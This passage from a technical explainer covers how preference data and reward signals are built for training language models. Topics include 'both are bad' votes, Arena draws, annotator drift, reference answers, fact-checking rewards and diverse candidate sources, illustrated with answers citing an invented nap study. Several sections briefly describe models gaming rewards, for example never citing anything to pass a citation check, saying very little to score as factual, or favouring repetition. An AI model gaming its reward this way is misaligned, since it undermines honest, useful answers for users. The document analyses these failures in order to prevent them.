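| Best of 32, cutoff at zero | 210 | 74 |
| Two rounds, cutoff at zero | 225 | 73 |
| Two rounds, raised cutoffs | 63 | 548 |

The raised cutoffs reduced false acceptances by 70%, but they also rejected another 474 acceptable reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Keeping the cutoff at zero saved time, because the system could often stop after the first round, but it didn't improve reliability.

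The middle row also shows that the 70% reduction came from the higher cutoffs. The outside option gave a score of zero a meaning, but Rho and Lee didn't compare their reward model with an ordinary one that had a carefully chosen cutoff. Their simulated annotators also followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumed, and never missed a bad review through inattention. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that people would reject two answers with the same invented citation.

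### Votes that developers throw away

Rejections are useful only if they stay in the data. Rho and Lee warn against removing even some of them to balance the dataset. Dropping half of the rejections at random raises every fitted score by log 2, or about 0.69, so an answer with a true score of −0.5 would appear acceptable. Rho and Lee treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs to be improved, for instance by training it to imitate better answers.

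NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets go further and exclude pairs in which both answers were rejected. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each pair. They could say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better, or choose "Neither response is valid". The researchers removed every pair for which even one annotator chose that last option. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference was filtered in the same way.

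When several annotators judge each pair, this rule removes many pairs. If each annotator has a 20% chance of rejecting a pair, a pair judged by five annotators stays in the dataset only about a third of the time. The rule makes sense for a dataset meant to train Bradley–Terry models, whose loss can't use rejections. But it deletes the votes that could have shown which pairs contained two bad answers.

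The instructions also reserved the option for egregious problems, which meant both answers had to deserve a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. If the answers could merely be improved, the annotator had to pick one. The nap answers should qualify, since the user asked for a study and neither answer supplies a real one. Two useful essays about sleep that each contain one invented reference probably wouldn't qualify. Annotators couldn't declare a tie either. If two answers seemed equally good, they had to slightly prefer the shorter one, so some labels in the dataset reflect only a difference in length.

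Chatbot Arena keeps "both are bad" votes in its data, but its ratings don't reflect that both answers were bad. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that users who can't pick a winner can click "tie" or "both are bad". The site ranks the chatbots with Bradley–Terry scores, and *Arena-Rank*, the ranking software LMArena later released, implements the same model.

Such a model has no natural way to represent a "both are bad" vote, so it is usually counted as a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that Arena's method treats a draw as a simultaneous win and loss, which pulls the two ratings together. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes they studied. In an earlier Arena log, ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 36%, so the draws in the 2025 paper probably include both kinds.

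Counting a rejection of both answers as a tie can reward a bad answer. Suppose a strong chatbot has a 91% chance of beating a weak one, and a user rejects both answers. Each chatbot gets half a win, which is worse than expected for the strong one and better than expected for the weak one, so the weak chatbot's rating goes up.

Tang and colleagues question whether draws should affect ratings. They went through three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. When they did not update the ratings after draws, their predictions were on average 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

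GPT-4.1 then graded 3,000 of the users' queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were almost unrelated to how close the two chatbots' ratings were. A draw is therefore more a sign of an easy or objective query than of equally able chatbots.

Combining the two kinds of draw may hide part of the pattern, though. Two good answers should be most common on easy queries and two bad ones on hard queries, so the effects would partly cancel. In the earlier log, people rejected both answers in 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts, compared with 17.2% on English prompts generally. A developer looking for shared flaws would need to count the two kinds of draw separately.

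### Rising standards

Counting "both are bad" votes separately creates another difficulty, because people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only votes between models that stayed the same throughout, which were either dated, fixed versions published by the developer or models whose weights anyone could download.

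On average, users rejected both answers in 17.1% of these votes. For the same pair of unchanged models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rankings were much more stable. In 2024, when users cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, with no trend over the year. "Both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month over the same period. (The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but far fewer votes came from that year.)

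Chen and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from people judging each answer against the AI they have become used to, so an unchanged model looks worse as others improve. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. A change in who was voting can't fully explain it either, because among voters who returned over at least a month, the same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later also started out stricter.

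In Rho and Lee's model, a stricter standard means a higher value for rejecting, which lowers the score of every answer. With ties counted as acceptances, the odds against rejection for the fourteen pairs fell from about 5.5 to 3.3, which lowers scores by log(5.5/3.3), or half a point. An answer that was half a point above the line in 2023 would have been on it in 2024. A reward model trained on both years' votes would learn an average of the two standards, and if most of the older votes were about weaker models, the change in standards could appear in its scores as a difference between the models.

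To correct for the drift, Chen and colleagues keep some unchanged models in the comparisons and use them to measure it. For each of 18 models, they estimated how much rejections had risen each month on pairs that didn't involve that model, then subtracted this from the model's own figures. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A developer collecting training data could do the same. Suppose annotators reject 15% of a fixed set of old pairs in January and 21% in June. If they reject 25% of a new model's pairs in June, that corresponds to about 19% by January's standard. Chen and colleagues note that reusing the same prompts and answers would be a stricter check than reusing the same models, because a fixed model still receives new prompts.

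The correction isn't always desirable. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether annotators raised their standards or found more mistakes by looking more closely. If annotators reject more answers in June because they have started looking up citations, the June labels are better, and adjusting them to match January's would hide the improvement. People's needs may also have changed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one.

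They also suggest asking, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable. With a single set of buttons, an annotator who rejects both answers can't also record which is better. On Arena, the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, not ties. With both questions, an annotator could record that A is the clearer of the nap answers and that neither is acceptable.

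### Finding out what was wrong

Even a correct rejection doesn't identify the flaw. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three annotators relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra choices, and explain their decisions. The researchers then sorted the pairs that a majority had called bad by the underlying problem:

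| Problem | Share of "both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers made harmful suggestions | 39% |
| Both contained misinformation or were irrelevant | 36% |
| Annotators had different criteria | 25% |

The last group has no agreed flaw, and the second mixes answers that invented facts with answers that merely missed the point. The sample was small, and Yeh and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which reward models disagreed with the original label, so the shares may not hold for the whole dataset. They do show that annotators can use the same button to reject answers for very different problems. A reward model trained on these rejections would have to learn from other examples whether to penalize danger, falsehood or irrelevance.

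A short list of reasons next to the button for rejecting both answers would help, as a rubric does for ratings. The HelpSteer3 form had checkboxes for incorrect information and for failing to address a false premise. However, ticking the same box for both answers wouldn't show that they contain the same error.

AI judges raise a further problem, because they may not use the option when they should. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems about matching people with one another or with goods. The models had to choose, from four or five proposed solutions, one that met a stated condition, or answer "none of the above". When no solution was valid, they chose "none of the above" at these rates:

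| Model | Correctly chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% |

None of the models chose it when a valid solution was present. When they were wrong, they nearly always picked a solution that met a weaker version of the condition.

Judging two chatbot answers is a different task, and newer models may do better. The wording of the option can also matter, and can cause the opposite error. In another of Hosseini and colleagues' tests, on questions about incomplete rankings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every answerable question correctly when replying freely, but its accuracy fell to 33% when it chose from a list that included "not enough information to decide".

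A judge that rarely rejects anything can make a flawed model look good. Suppose both answers are bad in 20% of pairs. A judge that recognizes 61% of those pairs will reject about 12% of all pairs, while one that recognizes 3% will reject fewer than 1%. The second judge's low rejection rate would result from its failure to recognize bad answers, although Rho and Lee regard a very low rate as a sign that the language model nearly always writes acceptable answers. A developer can check the judge by adding some pairs in which both answers cite papers known not to exist and counting how many it rejects.

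## Checking answers against an outside reference

An annotator can't tell from the two nap answers alone that the paper they cite is invented, and has to look it up, for example in a bibliographic database. A *reference answer* is an answer or fact from outside the model being trained that someone can use to check the model's answers. Here, the reference answer is that the database has no record of the paper. How much this helps depends on where the developer uses it.

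| Use of the reference | Result for the nap answers | Effect on the citation weight |
|---|---|---|
| A judge sees it but must pick A or B | A still wins for clarity | None |
| A program scores each answer against it | Both answers fail | Falls, if other answers pass |
| An editor corrects A, and a judge compares the correction with A | The correction wins | Falls by 0.5 in one step |

In the first row, the reference can affect the label only if the judge can also reject both answers or grade each one.

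### How much a reference helps a judge

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models as right or wrong, and five of those models then graded the same answers. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts when grading one answer at a time, measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

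| Reference in GPT-4o's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The expert's answer made the biggest difference on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, where a judge is most likely to share the error it is supposed to catch.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about solar cells whose answers a program had computed from 45,441 device records. Six systems produced 4,530 answers, of which about 20% were right. The researchers collected verdicts on single answers and on pairs. The single-answer verdicts are more useful here because each pair had exactly one correct answer, so the pair results don't show what happens when both are wrong.

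| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Claude Opus 5.5: wrong answers accepted | Claude Opus 5.5: right answers rejected | Qwen3-14B: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 45.7% |
| Retrieved passages and database queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 30.1% |
| The correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 would reject both of two wrong answers at least 99.8% of the time when given the correct answer, and at least 78% of the time without it. It did much worse on answers from a system that queried the database directly. Without the correct answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's errors, so it would reject both answers in somewhere between 7% and 53% of pairs. If both answers contained the same error, it would probably accept both or reject both, so the share of pairs in which it rejected both would probably be near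 the top of that range.

Without a reference, a judge choosing between two wrong answers relies on cues other than correctness. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that almost 60% of its comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. On these pairs, repeating material after the final answer made a response more likely to win. Even so, the comparisons ranked models in nearly the same order as their true accuracy on most of the benchmarks, and the more accurate model tended to win even when both answers were right or both were wrong. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but a reward model trained on the same labels could learn to favor repetition.

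A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it has learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones and asked 13 models to grade answers by the reference alone. On one set of questions, where each false reference was the right type of answer, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.3%, while GPT-5's fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference, but graded more accurately when the false reference matched what they had learned.

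Ignoring a false reference can be sensible, but a judge with the same misconception as the model being trained could also ignore a true one. GPT-4o's score of 0.81 suggests that a judge doesn't usually ignore a true reference when it merely doesn't know the answer. A widespread misconception may be harder for a reference to override.

### Scoring each answer with a program

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) can score answers without a judge. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with the known solution, and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. For the nap question, a program could extract the cited paper's title and authors and search for them in a database. Both nap answers would fail this check, no matter how clearly they were written.

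A scale that gives −1 for an invented paper, 0 for no paper and 1 for a real one would work better than a simple pass or fail. If an answer passes whenever all its cited papers exist, an answer with no citations always passes, and the model may learn never to cite anything. If only a real citation earns a point, an honest "I don't know of a study" scores 0, the same as a fabrication. Even with the three-point scale, the program would accept a real paper about naps and blood pressure, which doesn't answer the question.

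### Fact-checking as a reward

Catching the problem with the blood-pressure paper requires reading the paper. A fact-checking reward checks every claim in an answer against outside sources. One language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine finds passages about each, and another model decides whether the passages support the claim. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported.

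If each nap answer makes 10 claims and 3 of them describe the invented study, both answers score 0.7. A careful answer with 20 claims, 1 of them wrong, scores 0.95. But an answer containing only the claim "Sleep affects memory" scores 1, so a developer also has to reward usefulness, or the model will learn to say very little.

The checker makes mistakes as well. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three models whether 1,100 claims were supported, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, where guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the models scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the choice of model made little difference compared with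 having the source.

In another of their tests, a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source. But the passages have to contain the answer. Han and colleagues' retrieved passages barely helped Claude Opus 5.5 because many of their questions required a median or a count over far more papers than the judge saw. An invented paper has no passages to find, but a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete.

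Poor feedback can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to meet explicit instructions, such as length limits, after feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of instructions the answers followed fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised the share to 87%, and giving them an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. The experiment tested revision rather than training, but a reward from a checker without the relevant source could also push training in the wrong direction.

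### Rubrics from expert answers

An expert's answer can also supply the criteria for a rubric. For the nap question, a sleep researcher might name a real study, say what it measured, and mention that the sample was small. A developer could turn this into separate criteria: the cited study exists, the answer reports its result correctly, and the answer mentions the main limitation. Both nap answers would fail at least the first two, regardless of which answer was clearer.

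The judge still has to apply the criteria correctly, and expert criteria don't make judges' mistakes independent. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 92 errors their classifier made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics come from physicians. In these cases, 55.8% of three language models' verdicts repeated the classifier's error, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

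Even with the correct analysis, a model judge can grade badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of automated grading in law, describes a Polish study in which a model judge had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had failed all three for serious errors, with scores of 8 to 37. If a fabricated citation should fail an answer, the developer may need to make having none a condition for passing, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

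### Turning the shared flaw into the only difference

Annotators can also add a corrected answer to the comparison itself. When Meta collected preference data for Llama 3, released in 2024, annotators could improve the answer they had chosen by editing it or prompting the model to revise it. Some of the data therefore ranked three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

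In the nap example, an editor could replace the invented paper in A with "I don't know of a specific study I can cite" and leave the rest unchanged. Both versions are equally clear, so one training step lowers the citation weight by 0.5 and leaves the clarity weight at zero.

Comparing A with C, the separately written honest answer, would also lower the citation weight by 0.5. But C is a little less clear than A, so the same step would lower the clarity weight by 0.2, and the reward model would learn to score clear writing lower. Using a minimal edit instead of C would avoid this.

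Training on the edited, chosen and rejected answers preserves the lesson about clarity as well. If both weights start at zero, one step on the three pairs together moves the clarity weight to +1 and the citation weight to −1.

| Answer | Clarity | Invented citation | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrected | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: plainer, honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A: clear, fabricated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
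| B: muddled, fabricated | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The honest answer that nobody compared with anything now beats both fabrications.

This works only if the editor looks up the paper. An editor who just polishes the prose produces a third answer with the same invented citation, so the extra pairs don't train the reward model to penalize it. If every correction replaces a citation with an admission of ignorance, the reward model may also learn to penalize all citations. Including pairs in which a real citation is preferred to an unnecessary admission of ignorance would counteract this.

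Minimal edits are risky in DPO because a training step on two nearly identical answers can make both less likely. Replacing a whole sentence gives DPO a larger difference to learn from, but a developer should still check whether the corrected answer is becoming more likely.

### Fixed answers as anchors

An *anchor* is a fixed answer that many other answers are compared with. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses anchors to turn comparisons into rewards for reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the language model writes the anchors, usually eight. A reward model compares every new answer with each anchor, and the answer earns 0.1 points per win. If the anchors came from the current model instead, they would improve during training, so the same answer could earn less from one step to the next.

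The method improved general chat performance. With anchors and repeated votes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 41.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 35.8% when the reward was the probability of beating a single answer from the current model. Comparing the new answers with one another worked nearly as well, at 40.0%.

Neither result shows whether the anchors share the model's flaws. An anchor from the frozen copy is likely to contain the same invented paper as the answers it is supposed to measure. The table illustrates how much this matters for a group with the clear fabrication, the muddled one and an honest answer. It gives plausible numbers of wins and the resulting GRPO advantages, assuming the judge looks up the papers, prefers honest answers, and otherwise picks the clearer one.

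| Answer | Wins over 8 fabricated anchors | Advantage | Wins over 8 honest anchors | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, fabricated | 6 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Muddled, fabricated | 2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Honest | 8 | +1.07 | 4 | +1.41 |

Training with fabricated anchors makes the clear fabrication more likely, even though the judge has checked every citation, while training with honest anchors makes both fabrications less likely.

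If the group contains only the two fabrications, fabricated anchors give them advantages of +1 and −1, so the model learns to write clearer fabrications. Honest anchors beat both, so both advantages are zero and training at least doesn't reward the clearer one.

Adding more anchors from the same model probably won't help much. Wang and colleagues found that performance leveled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors, and they suspect that many were redundant. One honest anchor written by a person who has checked the facts would do more to expose the flaw.

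### When the reference is wrong

All of these methods depend on the reference being right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions they used, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. They also measured the effect of a wrong reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across five judges, agreement with the experts was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer, and only 0.21 with a deliberately corrupted one. With an answer to an unrelated question as the reference, agreement was 0.50.

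Experts don't have to write every reference themselves. GPT-4o's answers gave an agreement of 0.61 once people had confirmed that they were correct.

References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges who compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted only five but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may need a separate check of the facts. For example, a judge could easily reject a sound answer about naps because it cites a different real study from the one in the reference.

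The hardest errors to find are the ones the reference and the judges share. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, models each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and the judge's own error. A reference score is the sum of the true quality and its own error, but it may also include some of the judges' common error.

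For example, if true quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 0.8, two judges' scores have a covariance of K = 1.8, because they share both. A clean reference shares only true quality with the judges, so its covariance with them is 1. Subtracting this from 1.8 gives 0.8, the correct variance of the shared error.

Suppose the reference contains some of the shared error and its covariance with the judges is 1.2. A researcher who assumes the reference has none of this error will estimate the shared error at 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which is a quarter too low. If the reference contains all of the shared error, its covariance with the judges is also 1.8, and the judges appear to have no shared error.

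A second reference can reveal the problem, even if it is contaminated too. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two references' covariances with the judges, and P their covariance with each other. Then

variance of true quality = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

With M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1.1, this gives 0.3/0.3 = 1, which is correct. The formula is undefined if either reference contains all of the shared error, because the denominator is then zero.

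The method isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that true quality and a single shared error explain all the correlation between judges. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and both failed a check of the method's assumptions. The method also can't detect an additional error that affects every judge and every reference equally, because the formula counts that error as quality.

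For the nap question, this means checking the citation in a source that language models didn't write. A second chatbot might cite the same invented paper, so using its answer as the reference could make the fabrication look confirmed.

### Questions with many good answers

A request for a poem, a summary or advice has no single correct answer to use as a reference. Kumar and colleagues show how a reference can do harm in such cases. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in news summaries and varied the information they gave it.

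| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| A good human-written summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the human-written summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge did much worse when it was given a good human-written summary along with the article. Kumar and colleagues think it treated accurate sentences as errors when their facts weren't in the summary. A reference did help on questions with one right answer.

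Good answers can still help with open-ended requests if the judge uses them as examples of quality. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own answers with the help of high-quality references, then trained the models on the results. This worked better than imitating the references directly or judging without them. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Kumar and colleagues' judge needed the article to find unsupported sentences, while Shi and colleagues' models judged overall quality.

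When experts disagree, a single reference can make one view look like the only correct one. *SoK* describes a Thai study of bar-exam grading in which three examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answers. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. A developer could give the judge several reference answers, or use references only for factual claims, such as how long goldfish live.

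*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. GPT-5 writes a rubric from each prompt before training, and another model writes programs that check explicit requirements such as length. The reward combines the rubric marks, the programs' results and an overall score. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised four models' average scores on chat, writing and instruction-following benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

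The reward helped less with judging facts. On a benchmark that tests whether a reward picks out the best answer, one judge's accuracy rose by 9.2 points on precise instructions but only 2.7 on factual questions. A weaker judge gained 19.4 and 6.2 points. A program can count words without outside information. A rubric can include whether a cited paper exists, but the judge still has to find out whether it does.

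### When the model never writes the correct answer

Even a perfect check can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. If only one in a million of the model's answers is "I don't know of a nap study," almost every group of answers will contain only fabrications, and the equal penalties will cancel out.

A corrected pair doesn't have this problem, because the editor supplies the honest answer. But the model may still not write that answer after DPO training. With β = 0.1, making the correction e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely would raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%. Making the fabrication e¹⁰ times less likely would reduce the loss on the pair by the same amount, and could leave the correction's probability at one in a million.

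Imitation avoids that ambiguity because its loss falls only when the correction itself becomes more likely. A developer could therefore train the model to imitate some corrections first, then use the database check to reward honest answers once they appear in a few percent of samples.

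## Drawing the candidates from different sources

If a model nearly always invents a paper when asked about naps, a developer can get the second answer from another model or a person, who may admit to knowing no such study. Only one answer in the pair then contains an invented paper, and an annotator who looks it up can penalize the invention.

The number of mixed pairs depends on the two sources' flaw rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their flaws across prompts. Gorbett and colleagues use the first of these formulas, and the second follows from it:

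P(both flawed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

P(mixed) = p₁ + p₂ − 2 × P(both flawed).

The model that always has a flaw on one fifth of prompts and never on the rest can't produce a mixed pair from two of its own answers to the same prompt. If its answers are paired with those of a second model that fails on an independently chosen fifth of prompts, 32% of pairs are mixed, but if both models fail on the same fifth, no pairs are mixed.

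The share of mixed pairs, in which only one answer has the flaw, is at least the difference between the two models' flaw rates. If the first model has the flaw on 20% of prompts and the second on 5%, at least 15% of pairs are mixed, even if the first model fails on every prompt where the second does. So a second model that rarely has the flaw is useful even when its mistakes aren't independent of the first model's.

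Flaw rates can differ a lot between models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. If both answers came from the worst model, exactly one would contain a fabricated reference in at most about 3% of pairs. Pairing the worst model with the best would raise that to at least 88%, assuming these rates hold on the same prompts.

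### Where the second answer can come from

Mixing sources is an old practice. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, people compared summaries from the current model, earlier models and the people who wrote the posts. For Llama 2, Meta took answers from two model variants, though many of its safety pairs still had two unsafe answers. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists later datasets, some with mixed sources and some with a single source. UltraFeedback took four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 models, while BeaverTails, a safety dataset, used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

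Raising the temperature is the cheapest option, but it does little for the most entrenched errors.

A different prompt can change more. In the *HACK* experiments, rewording the context made models miss questions they had always answered correctly, so drawing one answer from each prompt would create a mixed pair. A developer can also use a prompt to discourage the flaw, for instance by telling the model to name a study only if it is sure the study exists, but no instruction can supply a fact the model never learned.

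Older checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model) help when the flaw appeared late in training. In one test, DPO made OLMo 3 give up correct answers under pushback 20 percentage points more often. If each pair had one answer from before DPO and one from after, only one answer would have the flaw in at least 20% of pairs on that test. Older checkpoints help less with a misconception learned from the original training text, because both versions probably have it.

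Human writers can help with flaws that most models share. On ELEPHANT's advice questions, people accepted the user's framing much less often than OLMo 3 did after the imitation step. At those rates, pairing a human answer with one from OLMo 3 would give a mixed pair, where only one answer accepts the framing, at least 26% of the time, compared with at most 19% for two OLMo 3 answers. But human writers are expensive, make mistakes of their own, and write in a recognizably different style.

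### Asking one model for different answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a single model write several deliberately different answers at once. They were studying values rather than errors. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a secular answer or one that draws on religious faith. If all the candidates are secular, the person's choice can't reveal a preference for a religious answer.

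The researchers used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy). They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

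They then checked how often a set of four answers contained at least one that expressed a given value, averaged across models.

| Value | Four independent answers, temperature 1 | Four deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The prompt for the second column asked for four responses "that represent diverse values" without naming any values. Raising the temperature was no substitute for this prompt, since coverage didn't rise steadily across temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. If traditional answers were equally likely on every prompt, 15% coverage from four answers would mean that each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, and a developer would need about 23 independent answers to reach 60% coverage.

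Zhang and colleagues call the method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Answers written together can have a negative ρ, which is impossible for two independent answers from one model.

To test whether the extra variety helped training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset about values, and built three sets of candidates. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers in one set independently and those in another with the diversity prompt. The third set contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models. GPT-4o picked whichever answer better fitted a target value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the 8-billion-parameter model closer to the target value after imitation and DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

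| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The full experiment covered four values, two model sizes and four methods: examples in the prompt, imitation, DPO and GRPO. One model's deliberately different answers beat the answers from 21 models in every combination except one of the 32, which used examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model toward survival values. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, the win rates measure how well each model learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the value, not whether its answers became more useful.

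The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different answers and one ordinary one. In later turns, all four were deliberately different.

The method should carry over to flaws that a model can avoid but usually doesn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models they tested know about other values but don't express them by default. Sycophancy is often similar, since a model can challenge a premise when told to, though not always well. An unknown birthday is different, because a model can give four different dates that are all wrong. For the nap question, a developer could ask for one answer that names a study and one that doesn't, which would give a mixed pair even if the model knows no real study.

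The prompt also has to specify the right kind of variety. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the two answers in a pair as equally agreeable more often in Community Alignment than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. The comparison between datasets is rough because their prompts differ, but asking for diverse values evidently doesn't guarantee a candid answer.

### Do other models make different mistakes?

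The evidence seems contradictory on how often different models make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another.

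Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Suppose one model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 open questions. A second model gets 60 of these right, gives a different wrong answer to 24, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model to 16. On 10 of those 16, it gives that answer every time. Tan and colleagues' measure would be 10%, because it counts only the 10 repeated matches, out of all 100 questions. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 40%, because it counts all 16 matches, out of the 40 questions both models got wrong.

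Question format adds to the gap. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the leaderboard with 42% agreement, where most questions had ten options, chance agreement was 12.7%. Open questions have so many possible wrong answers that chance matches are rare. Agreement in Kim and colleagues' data was still well above chance, so the models do share some mistakes.

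More accurate models shared more of them, even after the researchers accounted for who developed each model. Flawed questions may explain part of this. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a similar test and found seven questions where at least 36 of them chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they would make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors because it makes fewer.

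Gorbett and colleagues (2026) used a third format, in which pairs of models judged the same fixed claims. A model can be wrong about a false claim only by accepting it, so when both models are wrong, they make the same mistake. The researchers therefore measured the share of false claims that both models accepted. They used two kinds of probe to read verdicts from the models' internal representations. With one kind, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

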